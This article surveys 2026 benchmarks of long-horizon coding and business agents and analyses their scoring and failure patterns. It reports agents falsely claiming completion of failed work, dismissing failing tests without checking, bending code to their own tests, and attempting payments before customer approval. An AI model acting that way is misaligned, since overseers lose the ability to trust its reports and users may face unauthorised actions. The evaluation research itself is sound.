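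Claude Opus 4.7 came close to solving gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. The model worked for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Its best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on one unusual case in a command for editing dates, so the task remains unsolved under the strict rule that every test must pass. That rule is very demanding for programs of this size, because an agent with a 99.95% chance of passing each of 2,001 independent tests would pass them all only about 37% of the time.

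Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the full benchmark came out in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex programs. The benchmark's creators estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Anthropic has since released three newer Opus models. The leaderboard now covers only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, with limits of seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with the 56%. The 19-day run in The Decoder's title, which cost $2,600, would exceed the new time limit.

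Because the original programs are public, Epoch AI checked whether the models had memorised them. It found that agents rebuilt some programs that the models showed no sign of remembering, and failed on others that the models did seem to remember. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

MirrorCode also makes it unusually easy for an agent to catch its mistakes. The agent can run the original program whenever it is unsure what a command should do, and it can test its own program against the visible cases at any time. Success over 14 hours under these conditions shows that an agent can keep a large piece of work consistent when it can check each part, but most software projects have no finished version to check against.

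SWE-Marathon has 20 long tasks, including reproducing software libraries, speeding up algorithms and building copies of commercial web products. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) extends the last group to 12 products, such as the appointment-booking service Calendly and the online-shop platform Shopify. The agent starts with an empty folder and a detailed specification. Half of the score comes from 39 to 187 automatic tests of the product's backend. The other half comes from a second AI agent that opens the finished product in a browser and tries to use it.

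In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol led with 74%, one point ahead of GPT-5.5. Across the eight models in the study, the copies passed 79% of the tests for logging in but only 50% of those for simultaneous requests and 43% of those for dates and times. Two people could book the same slot in 16 of 24 attempts to copy Calendly, and two customers could both buy the last item in stock in 22 of 24 attempts to copy Shopify. Chauhan and colleagues point out that an established codebase usually handles such cases already, so an agent that only edits it never has to identify them.

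Some reported gaps within single products are larger, such as 84% on basic features and 33% on scheduling for Calendly. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they compare the groups of tests that models handled best and worst, and any uneven results would show a gap between those.

The two halves of the score can differ sharply. On a copy of HubSpot, a system for managing sales contacts, GPT-5.5 passed about 85% of the automatic tests but only about 14% of the browser checks. Most of the features worked, but users could not reach many of them through the interface.

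### Private code and short instructions

All ten tasks in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) come from private codebases licensed from companies. The code was never public, so models cannot have memorised it. In one task, the agent must fix a company's billing system, which issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax in any of these cases. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice.

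The instruction is one paragraph long, and the agent has to find the rest in the code and the connected services. There are ten tasks with eight runs each, and the score is the share of those 80 runs that resolve the task. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8% (31 runs), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% (27 runs). With so few tasks, a slightly different selection could easily reverse that order.

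Some models rank differently on Real-SWE than on Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 37.3% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 19.1%. On Real-SWE, Gemini resolved 31.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. Part of the reversal may be due to the harness, since Gemini ran in Google's own on Real-SWE and in a minimal one on Terminal-Bench. Another possible reason is that the tasks require different skills, such as understanding a company's tax rules on Real-SWE and configuring a server on Terminal-Bench.

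### What partial credit adds

The leading scores on these five benchmarks look comparable, but the percentages count different things.

| Benchmark | Leading score | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% (Opus 5.5, October 2026) | runs that pass completely |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | average partial score |
| MirrorCode, original set | 56% (Opus 4.7, mid-2026) | tasks with every test passed |
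| SWE-Marathon-Ext | 74% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) | tests and browser checks passed |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% (Fable 5.1, September 2026) | runs that pass completely |

An agent could score about 70% on FrontierSWE either by completing 70% of every task or by finishing 24 of the 34 tasks and making no progress on the other ten. A pass rate, however, doesn't show how far the failed runs got.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both pass rates and step scores for the same runs. Its 20 tasks come from university assignments and real engineering work, and take an expert more than 16 hours each on average. It excludes assignments that OpenAI's coding agent Codex already handled well, which lowers the scores. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 16.7% of its runs and completed an average of 50.7% of the required new work (its step score).

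The spread of the step scores is more informative than the average. Each agent attempted every task three times, so the percentages for Opus 4.6 correspond to 60 runs:

| Share of the new work completed | Runs |
|---|---|
| less than 30% | 23 |
| 30% to just under 60% | 12 |
| 60% to just under 80% | 6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 7 |
| all of it | 12 |

Only seven runs were near misses, while 23 completed less than 30% of the new work. So unlike with gotree, the low pass rate does not come mainly from strict grading of almost finished work.

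Twelve runs completed all the new work, but only ten passed because the other two caused regressions. Regressions were also common in the other unsuccessful runs. Opus 4.6 kept an average of 99.1% of the existing behaviour intact, yet it caused at least one regression in 13 of the 60 runs. An agent can also avoid regressions by completing little of the new work. DeepSeek-V3.1 broke existing behaviour least often of the nine models, but it also completed the smallest share of the new work.

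### Where a run went wrong

Feng and colleagues conclude from the many low step scores that agents usually fail early in a task. The scores alone don't establish this, because they measure how much works at the end, not when the agent went wrong. An agent might build nine of ten features correctly and then, in its last edit, break the command that starts the program. Every test would fail, and the run would look like an early failure.

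A single mistake can also cause many tests to fail. Chauhan and colleagues saw this in copies of Rippling, a personnel system in which employees earn leave at a rate that depends on how long they have worked for the company. In 17 of 24 attempts, the copy got the rate slightly wrong at one of the tenure thresholds, which also affected later tests that relied on an employee's leave balance. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor measure of the number of separate mistakes.

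Feng and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs to learn more about why agents fail. Some agents repeated a failing command until they ran out of steps, some edited the code when the problem was in the computer's setup, and some forgot earlier constraints. The researchers also gave Opus 4.6 a human-written plan without any code, and its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. Poor planning evidently accounts for many of the failures. But a plan also supplies knowledge that the agent may have lacked, so we can't tell from the gain whether the agent had lost track of what it was doing or had never known how to do the task.

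A final grade cannot distinguish those two cases, even with many repeated runs. Suppose a task has 20 stages, and one agent always succeeds at 19 of them but has a 36% chance at the other. A second agent has an independent 95% chance at every stage. Both complete the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so their pass@k and pass^k are almost identical. The first agent needs to improve at one skill, while the second needs to make fewer mistakes across all stages.

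Separate tests for each stage would reveal the difference, as long as a mistake at one stage did not also cause later stages to fail their tests. When mistakes carry over, as with the leave balances, finding the difference requires trials that start from correct earlier work, and these benchmarks do not include such trials.

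## Results on coding tasks that build on the agent's own code

Several benchmarks from 2026 give an agent a series of requests for one codebase. Each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, even if that code is wrong. A verifier grades every step, so the results show where a run first went wrong, which a single final grade cannot show.

### Many steps passed, few tasks solved

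The steps are largest in Multi-step SWE, the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, with its budget of two to four hours per step. Nine models attempted each of the 69 tasks four times, and a run counted as a solution only if it passed every step. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Steps passed | Runs that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
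| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The order of the top two models is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

Across all models, 15.0% of runs succeeded on tasks that involved speeding up an existing library, and 13.9% on tasks that involved moving an old application to newer software. Only 2.9% succeeded on version-upgrade tasks, such as the one for the Lua interpreter.

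In the first fifth of the steps, only 34.9% of runs had passed everything so far, and by the last fifth 9.0% had. About two thirds of runs therefore failed a step early, when they had little or no earlier work of their own to build on.

A decline in pass rates later in a chain is hard to interpret, as a task about the Ethereum blockchain shows. The agent writes a C program that processes transactions under Ethereum's original rules, then updates it for 13 later versions of the rules. Of the 36 runs, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps, 10 to 12 passed each of the next four, and only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three. Defects may have accumulated, but the last three versions also introduce new kinds of transaction and difficult cryptography. Failing one step also did not always prevent a run from passing the next. Six runs passed the final step and only three passed the one before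 it, so at least three passed the final step after failing the previous one.

### Why failures come in runs

Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass but only 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain almost all of this gap, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that 380 of 1,000 runs are on easy tasks, where the agent has an 80% chance at every step, and 620 are on hard tasks, where it has a 7% chance. No step has any effect on the next. The first two steps would then turn out as follows:

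| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first step | 304 | 43 | 347 |
| Passed the first and then the second | 243 | 3 | 246 |
| Failed the first step | 76 | 577 | 653 |
| Failed the first and then passed the second | 61 | 40 | 101 |

The agent passes the second step 70.9% of the time after passing the first (246 of 347 runs) and 15.5% of the time after failing it (101 of 653). These figures are close to the real ones, even though nothing carries over from one step to the next. Most runs that pass the first step are on easy tasks and most that fail it are on hard ones, so the first result mainly indicates whether the task is easy or hard.

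Differences between models have the same effect. The real percentages pool nine models, and a failed step is more likely to come from a weak model, which is also more likely to fail the next step. Inherited defects may still contribute to the gap, but these two percentages are not enough to tell how much.

### The same stage after a pass and after a failure

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a comparison that holds the task fixed. They took 73 features from the histories of 53 public projects and divided each into the 2 to 10 stages in which developers had extended it. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds one that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets jobs accept files. The agent works in one continuous session and never learns whether a stage passed. After the last stage, a further set of tests checks the whole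 feature.

Ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs but delivered a working feature in 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, passed the first stage in 83.6% of runs and delivered a working feature in 49.3%.

The repeated chance of failing at each stage could produce a drop of this size. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, and 70.1% of later stages when they had passed every earlier one. At those rates, a four-stage feature would succeed about 22% of the time (0.627 × 0.701³), even though no stage is harder than the first. Wang and colleagues also found no downward trend from the second stage onwards among runs that had passed every earlier stage. However, those runs tend to come from strong agents working on easy features, which could hide a real decline.

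Agents passed a stage's tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of cases after passing the previous stage, but in only 22.6% after failing it. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared results on the 109 stages that some agents had reached after a pass and others after a failure. Averaged over those stages, the pass rates were 72.6% after a pass and 29.0% after a failure.

Both groups faced the same stages, so task difficulty cannot explain this 44-point gap, but differences between agents could explain part of it. Over the whole benchmark, the best agent passed the new-behaviour tests in 68.4% of stages and the worst in 40.3%, a difference of 28 points. The difference may be larger on these 109 stages, which exclude those where every agent had passed the previous stage or every agent had failed it. An agent may also be unusually good or bad at a particular feature.

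More direct evidence comes from an analysis of the failures. Three language models used the agents' code, the records of the runs and the hidden test results to classify whether a defect from an earlier stage caused each failure. They attributed 47.1% of failures after the first stage entirely to such defects and another 25.9% partly to them. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 90 cases without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on every one.

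So inherited defects are common in this benchmark. The labels do not show how often the agent would have passed if it had started from correct code, because an agent that inherits a defect may also make a new mistake. Agents rarely recovered after a failure. Only 14 of the 525 runs that failed at least one stage ended with a working feature.

### Why agents leave their mistakes in place

The agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. This suggests that agents have more trouble detecting errors than repairing them, though the errors they notice may also be easier to fix.

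In 73.8% of stages, the last tests the agent ran all passed, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

The agent often dismissed failing self-tests. In 367 stages, its last self-test result was a failure, and in 321 of these it declared that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of the 321.

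Unfair hidden tests would produce the same pattern, so one of the researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every stated criterion and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of these stages, the specifications explicitly stated the first hidden expectation that the agent missed. In 12, that expectation followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 it followed from the project's original code.

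Zeng and colleagues found the same overconfidence on much larger steps. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. Agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete. In another 26%, the agent named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. When an agent reported success without reservation, the verifier still failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since its steps failed 26% of the time when it reported success without reservation and 43% of the time overall.

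When the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, so agents might not succeed even if they used the remaining time.

What the agent checked its work against seems to matter more. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote software that arranges the elements of a web page. The software passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floating elements, which text flows around. The public tests included two cases of this kind, while the hidden tests included 22. If an agent misreads a specification and writes tests based on that misreading, code with the same error will pass them. In another run, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and reversed the arguments of a command to satisfy a test it had written itself, although the official standard was in its workspace.

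Successful runs used an independent check more often than failed runs did. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance tool from packages on the machine and fixed the bugs it found. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon compared its work with only one other implementation.

Agents can even treat inherited code as the standard of correctness. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a library for 3D scanning data, its program returned "not a number" where the documentation called for zero. The agent accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common each mistake is.

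### Breaking what already worked

Regressions were rare in FeatureArc. Only 3.3% of runs that ended with a working feature had broken something else in the project. Two software maintenance benchmarks report far more, largely because they measure regressions differently.

*SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 155 successive releases of nine Python packages, arranged in 12 chains. Agents had to turn each release into the next, building on their own earlier code. On average, they passed 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour and broke roughly one working test for every two they fixed. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% and broke about one for every four it fixed.

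One faulty import can stop hundreds of tests from running, so Lam and colleagues gave agents an error report and one chance to repair the problem whenever the tests could not run properly. This raised average precision, the share of tests fixed out of all tests fixed or broken, from 54.0% to 65.4%.

The instructions mattered even more in one chain of releases of pytest, a testing tool. Opus 4.7's precision was 7.8% when it received only a description of each problem, and 88.1% when the instructions also stated the expected behaviour and the limits on what could change. The share of new-behaviour tests it passed rose only from 62.6% to 66.1%. GPT-5.5's precision rose similarly. With a single chain, one severe breakage could account for much of the effect, but a high regression count clearly doesn't have to mean that an agent can't preserve old behaviour.

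The second benchmark, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gives the agents feedback on what is still failing. Its 100 tasks are built from pairs of versions of the same project, on average 233 days of development apart. The release described in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) has 226 tasks. In each round, an "architect" agent sees which tests fail and writes up to five requirements, then a "programmer" agent changes the code. There are up to 20 rounds, and neither agent may run the tests itself.

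Most of the 20 models broke a working test at some point in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models completed more than half of the tasks without breaking one. This measure counts every break, including those the agents later repair, whereas FeatureArc's 3.3% counts only damage that remains in otherwise successful runs.

Chen and colleagues also report that regressions become more frequent in later rounds. The trend appeared in 12 of 20 models, which is too close to half to be good evidence that agents get worse over successive rounds. The easy requirements also tend to come first, so the harder work in later rounds could explain the trend.

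### Code that gets harder to extend

Agents could also write code that passes the current tests but makes later changes harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 36 problems in which an agent starts from an empty folder and extends its own program over three to eight checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints it adds support for other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic repairs. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses its internal design.

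The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity here is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with each added branch. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

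In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function's mass therefore rose from about 80 to about 1,425. If all the other functions were simple and their combined mass stayed at 320, erosion would have risen from 0.20 to 0.82. Much of the growth came from handling seven command-line options with near-identical blocks of code instead of one shared function.

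Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 human-written Python projects. Orlanski and colleagues also found that erosion grew about five times as much from one checkpoint to the next as it did between sampled versions of the human projects. The comparison of growth is less fair, because a checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while most changes to an established project affect little of its code.

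None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Without the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, the figure is 28.1%, so the model failed an older requirement at nearly half of the checkpoints where its new work was correct.

Decay in the code's structure does not seem to explain many of these failures. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was close to zero (−0.018), while the correlation for program length was −0.212. Asking for cleaner code did not raise pass rates either. An instruction listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints the model passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

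The next checkpoint tended to cost more when the existing program was longer (correlation 0.50) or more eroded (0.17). Over three to eight checkpoints, poor structure is more clearly linked to extra cost than to failure. The problems are too short to show whether this would still hold after fifty checkpoints.

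## Results in business software with tools, records and policies

Unlike coding agents, which can usually run some tests before they stop, agents that issue refunds or move money seldom have any tests to run and can't always undo their actions. They must also follow written rules, which may be long, scattered or out of date. Several benchmarks test agents under these conditions without giving them colleagues to consult.

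### Customer service under a written policy

In the original τ-bench, an agent must follow a written policy while serving a simulated customer, and the verifier grades the final state of the database. Yao and colleagues set 115 of the 165 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

Later versions come from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. τ²-bench (2025) added a telecom company whose customers also have tools, so the agent sometimes has to talk a customer through a step. τ³-bench (March 2026) added voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread across many internal documents.

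On the older tasks, the best text models now succeed about 85% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Sierra reports that the success rate of voice agents rose from 30% to 67% in the eight months to April 2026. The banking tasks are much harder. In May 2026 the best agent solved about 37% of them on a single run, a figure inferred from the 63 points of headroom that Sierra gives. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists an October 2026 model from the German company Aleph Alpha that scored 94.7% on the telecom tasks but only 38.1% on the banking tasks. The need to search for the rules may explain much of the gap, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

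Older airline scores should be read with caution because 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or conflicts with the policy, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. τ³-bench includes fixes to the older tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

### Rules that apply throughout the work

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds workflows from a large payments company as 50 tasks, to catch agents that break a rule on the way to a correct result. The agent starts with nine tools that let it find and use 601 business functions. It also has 789 documents, which mix current rules with outdated ones and with rules for other products. A simulated customer answers questions and approves transactions.

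In one task, the customer owes two suppliers $300 and $400 and will pay at most $75 in bank charges. An earlier transfer that bounced has already cost $20. For another $20, the agent can guarantee that one of the two payments arrives in full. The other payment has to go by the standard route, where an intermediary bank deducts a fee and the agent must send a top-up to cover it. If the agent uses the guarantee on the $300 payment, the fee on the $400 payment is $35 and the top-up costs $5, bringing the total charges to $80. This exceeds the customer's limit, even though both suppliers receive the right amount and neither payment looks wrong on its own.

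A run passes only if the agent achieves what the customer asked for, follows the rules on approvals and limits at every point, and leaves protected records alone. Software checks all three conditions using the final records and the event log.

| Model | Reached the goal | Followed the process rules | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 94.7% | 61.3% |
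| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38.0% | 94.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% |

The order of the top two is uncertain because Opus 5 ran each task only once. GPT-6 Sol ran each task three times and passed all three runs on 40.0% of the tasks. Of its 58 failed runs, 53 missed the goal and five reached it but broke a rule.

Zhao and colleagues tested what made the tasks difficult by giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash some of the information it would otherwise have to find. Its success rate rose from 43.3% to 50.0% when it was given the relevant documents, and to 70.0% when the opening message contained everything the customer knew. The agent still had to remember those facts over a long run, so the second gain probably comes more from not having to ask for them than from remembering them better. Knowing everything at the start also makes planning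 easier.

The same model made an average of 191 tool calls per run, while the reference solutions average 112. Nearly all the extra calls were database queries and document searches. Some of this reading was useful. Stopping every run at twice the length of its reference solution would have lowered the success rate from 43.3% to 26.7%, although an agent that knew about the limit might have searched less.

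### A failed run, step by step

One run shows how an early mistake can disappear from the final records. The customer wanted interest corrections and two payments to an accountant: a $60 retainer at minute 0 and $40 more by minute 2. The account held $60 and had to stay at or above $20.

| Event | Balance afterwards | At least $20? |
|---|---|---|
| The run begins | $60.00 | yes |
| The agent pays the $60 retainer | $0.00 | no |
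| An $18.66 refund arrives | $18.66 | no |
| The agent posts a $50 adjustment | $68.66 | yes |
| The agent pays the remaining $40 | $28.66 | yes |

The run first went wrong when paying the retainer left the account with a zero balance. The payment system accepted the call, so the agent got no sign that it had broken a rule. By the end, the accountant had both payments and the account was above $20, but the run failed because the balance had been too low earlier. The account needed at least $80 before the agent could safely pay the retainer. A valid order of actions existed, because Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks with a reference solution that meets every requirement.

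The agent made the payment call correctly but overlooked or misapplied a limit. To tell whether this was an interaction failure, one would have to give the agent that payment alone, with the limit stated beside it, and see whether it still emptied the account.

### Work across many applications

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) covers office workflows in 47 simulated applications, including email, calendars and sales records. Shepard and Salimans modelled the tasks on automations set up by customers of their employer, Zapier. The agent has one tool to search descriptions of about 500 operations and another to execute the operations. It receives a single request and cannot ask questions.

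Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The sales records contain three companies with similar names, and the spreadsheets contain an old and a new exchange rate, as well as an old and a new category for the customer. An email gives the rule for choosing the team. With the newest entries, the deal is worth €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000 and the notice goes to the executive team. An agent that uses the old category can make every later tool call without error and still notify the wrong team.

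The agent passes the task only if the final state passes every one of the verifier's checks. Some checks require a change, such as updating the deal's status, and others forbid one, such as sending a notice to the wrong team.

In April 2026 the best model on Zapier's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By early December the best score in each department ranged from 43.3% in human resources to 68.0% in marketing and operations. Different models and settings lead in different departments, so no single model can average more than about 58%. Zapier has revised the benchmark since April, so some of the rise may come from corrected tasks.

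Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives partial credit on the private tasks, and its scores are much higher. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the required changes but scored 79.3% after deductions for violations. Small, older models had the fewest violations, and Gemma 3 27B had none, probably because an agent that changes little has few chances to break a rule.

Strict grading, in which a task passes only if every check passes, can by itself produce a large gap between partial and full scores. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 checks over 657 tasks, or about 18 per task. With that many checks, an agent with a small error rate on each one can fail a large share of the tasks.

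Shepard and Salimans also ran the tasks with hints, to confirm that the tasks were solvable. The hints named the operations to use and gave clues about the inputs, but the agent still had to look up the values and change the right records. With hints, small models such as Claude Haiku scored roughly 80% to 100%, whereas Haiku 4.5 completed only 1.5% of the tasks without them. Haiku's main obstacle was therefore working out what to look for and what to do, much more than carrying out the chain of calls. The hints presumably also shortened the search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chain's length. Narrowing the choice of tools helped much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 9.6% to 14.3% when it received only the tools that each task needed, in a simpler format.

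Agents often gave up when a first search found nothing, or handled only some items on a list but reported the whole list as done. Opus 4.7 falsely reported completion in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91% of its failures.

Toolathlon tests similar work in real software. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes its 108 tasks, which cover 32 applications with a total of 604 tools. In one task, the agent collects each student's latest homework submission from emails, runs the program and enters a mark of 10 or 0 in the course system. The instructions often leave out details that the agent can infer from existing records, such as how to format a new entry. Each task has its own script that checks the result.

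In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 38.6% on a single run. It solved 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three runs and 20.4% in all three. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the analysis of task length is still useful. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns agents took. The group with the fewest turns was generally the easiest, but the other two were about equally hard. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest tasks than on the middle group.

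Li and colleagues suspect that agents often stop before they have looked at enough of the available information. Stopping early would also distort the grouping, because a task that agents abandon counts as short even if finishing it takes many turns.

Tools caused some failures directly. In roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, a tool returned more text than the harness could pass on at once, such as the full source of a web page. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though many of the tasks were simple, such as comparing prices. The number of failed tool calls did not predict which models scored well. Error messages can help an agent learn how a tool works.

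### A simulated year in business

In some benchmarks, the agent runs a company for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end, with no final task to complete. The harness discards old parts of the conversation, so the agent must write down whatever it will need later. Feedback on a decision can also come long after the agent makes it.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a startup with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent accepts contracts, assigns staff and moves the clock forward. About a third of its clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the required work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Nothing identifies these clients, so the agent has to notice that their contracts keep failing. It sees only the last 20 turns and its own notes, which the harness adds to every prompt.

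Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million over three runs, and seven of the 12 models ended with less than they started with. Notes were the best single predictor of success. The three best models recorded which clients to avoid, while two thirds of all runs had no such list. With only 12 models, this does not show that taking notes caused the profits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often per turn than GLM-5 but averaged $103,000, compared with $1.21 million for GLM-5.

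In one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, along with a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. The notes were in the prompt, so lost context can't explain this. He et al. see a gap between reasoning and execution. The benchmark's instructions include "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", which conflicts with the one-contract rule. They may have contributed, but they don't explain why the model ignored the formula.

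Keeping more of the conversation did not reliably help. He and colleagues tested four models with windows of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. GPT-5.4 earned the most with 20 turns, and the other three earned the most with 30. All four did worse with windows longer than their best one, so forgetting is not the only thing that limits these agents.

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 18 models. Each model managed up to four online shops in five separate runs. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and bargains with suppliers, about a quarter of whom turn fraudulent. It can store up to 20 notes. When the conversation passes 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

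GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, averaging ¥1.43 million at the end of the year, although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding fraud and at bargaining but ranked near the middle on profit. In YC-Bench, by contrast, 47% of bankruptcies came from failing to spot dishonest clients. A repeated mistake matters less when the business earns enough elsewhere to cover the losses.

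Few agents seemed to learn from experience. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. The prices alone don't show whether the agents failed to record earlier deals or recorded them but didn't use them.

### Grading the result or the way there

Shepard and Salimans grade only the final state because an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. An agent that updates a record five times instead of once costs more to run but still completes the task. Zhao and colleagues object that an unauthorised payment remains a violation even if the money later comes back.

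BizAgentBench checks an agent's steps against conditions that any valid solution must satisfy, such as approval coming before payment. It doesn't compare the agent's calls with a fixed list, because that would unfairly fail valid alternatives. Zhao and colleagues tested the checks on alternative solutions that should pass and on deliberate violations that should fail.

Judging by the goal alone would make little difference for the strongest models. It would leave Opus 5's success rate unchanged and raise GPT-6 Sol's by about three points. It would raise Qwen3.8-27B's by about nine points, enough to move it from below Muse Spark 1.3 to above it.

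Much of Qwen's difference comes from actions that had no effect. In eight of the 14 runs where it reached the goal but broke a rule, it tried to execute a request before the customer had approved it, and the system refused. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the same mistake in one run. The customer then approved and the payment went through correctly, but the run still counted as a failure. The refusal could mean that the company's safeguards worked, but it could also mean that the agent would have moved the money without permission if they had been missing. If Qwen's eight runs counted as passes, its success rate would rise from 32.7% to as much as 38.0%, level with Muse Spark.

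A final-state check can catch some forbidden steps if the applications keep a record of them. For example, an email to the wrong team stays in the sent folder, which AutomationBench checks. A verifier that read the account's full transaction history, not just its closing balance, would also have caught the early $60 payment.

Final-state checks can also be unfair if they are too literal. In a published AutomationBench example, the agent must create a task for a fire drill and then notify a chat channel. One check requires the message to contain the exact text "Due: 2026-02-18". Unless the full version of the task specifies that format, an agent that created the task correctly but wrote "due 18 February" would fail.

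## Results in simulated workplaces with colleagues

In the business benchmarks above, an agent can find what it needs in records and documents, or by asking a single customer. Office workers also depend on colleagues, who know things nobody has written down and whose approval they may need. Barres and colleagues distinguish organisational difficulty, which comes from other people, from the technical difficulty of the work itself. They report that fewer than a quarter of 522 prominent benchmarks are described as covering organisational difficulty.

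*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early example, simulates a small software company with internal websites and data. The agent browses the web, writes code, runs programs and messages co-workers, who mostly provide information. In benchmarks from late 2026, colleagues may also delay the agent, refer it to someone else or have the authority to approve its proposed actions.

### Requirements spread across a company

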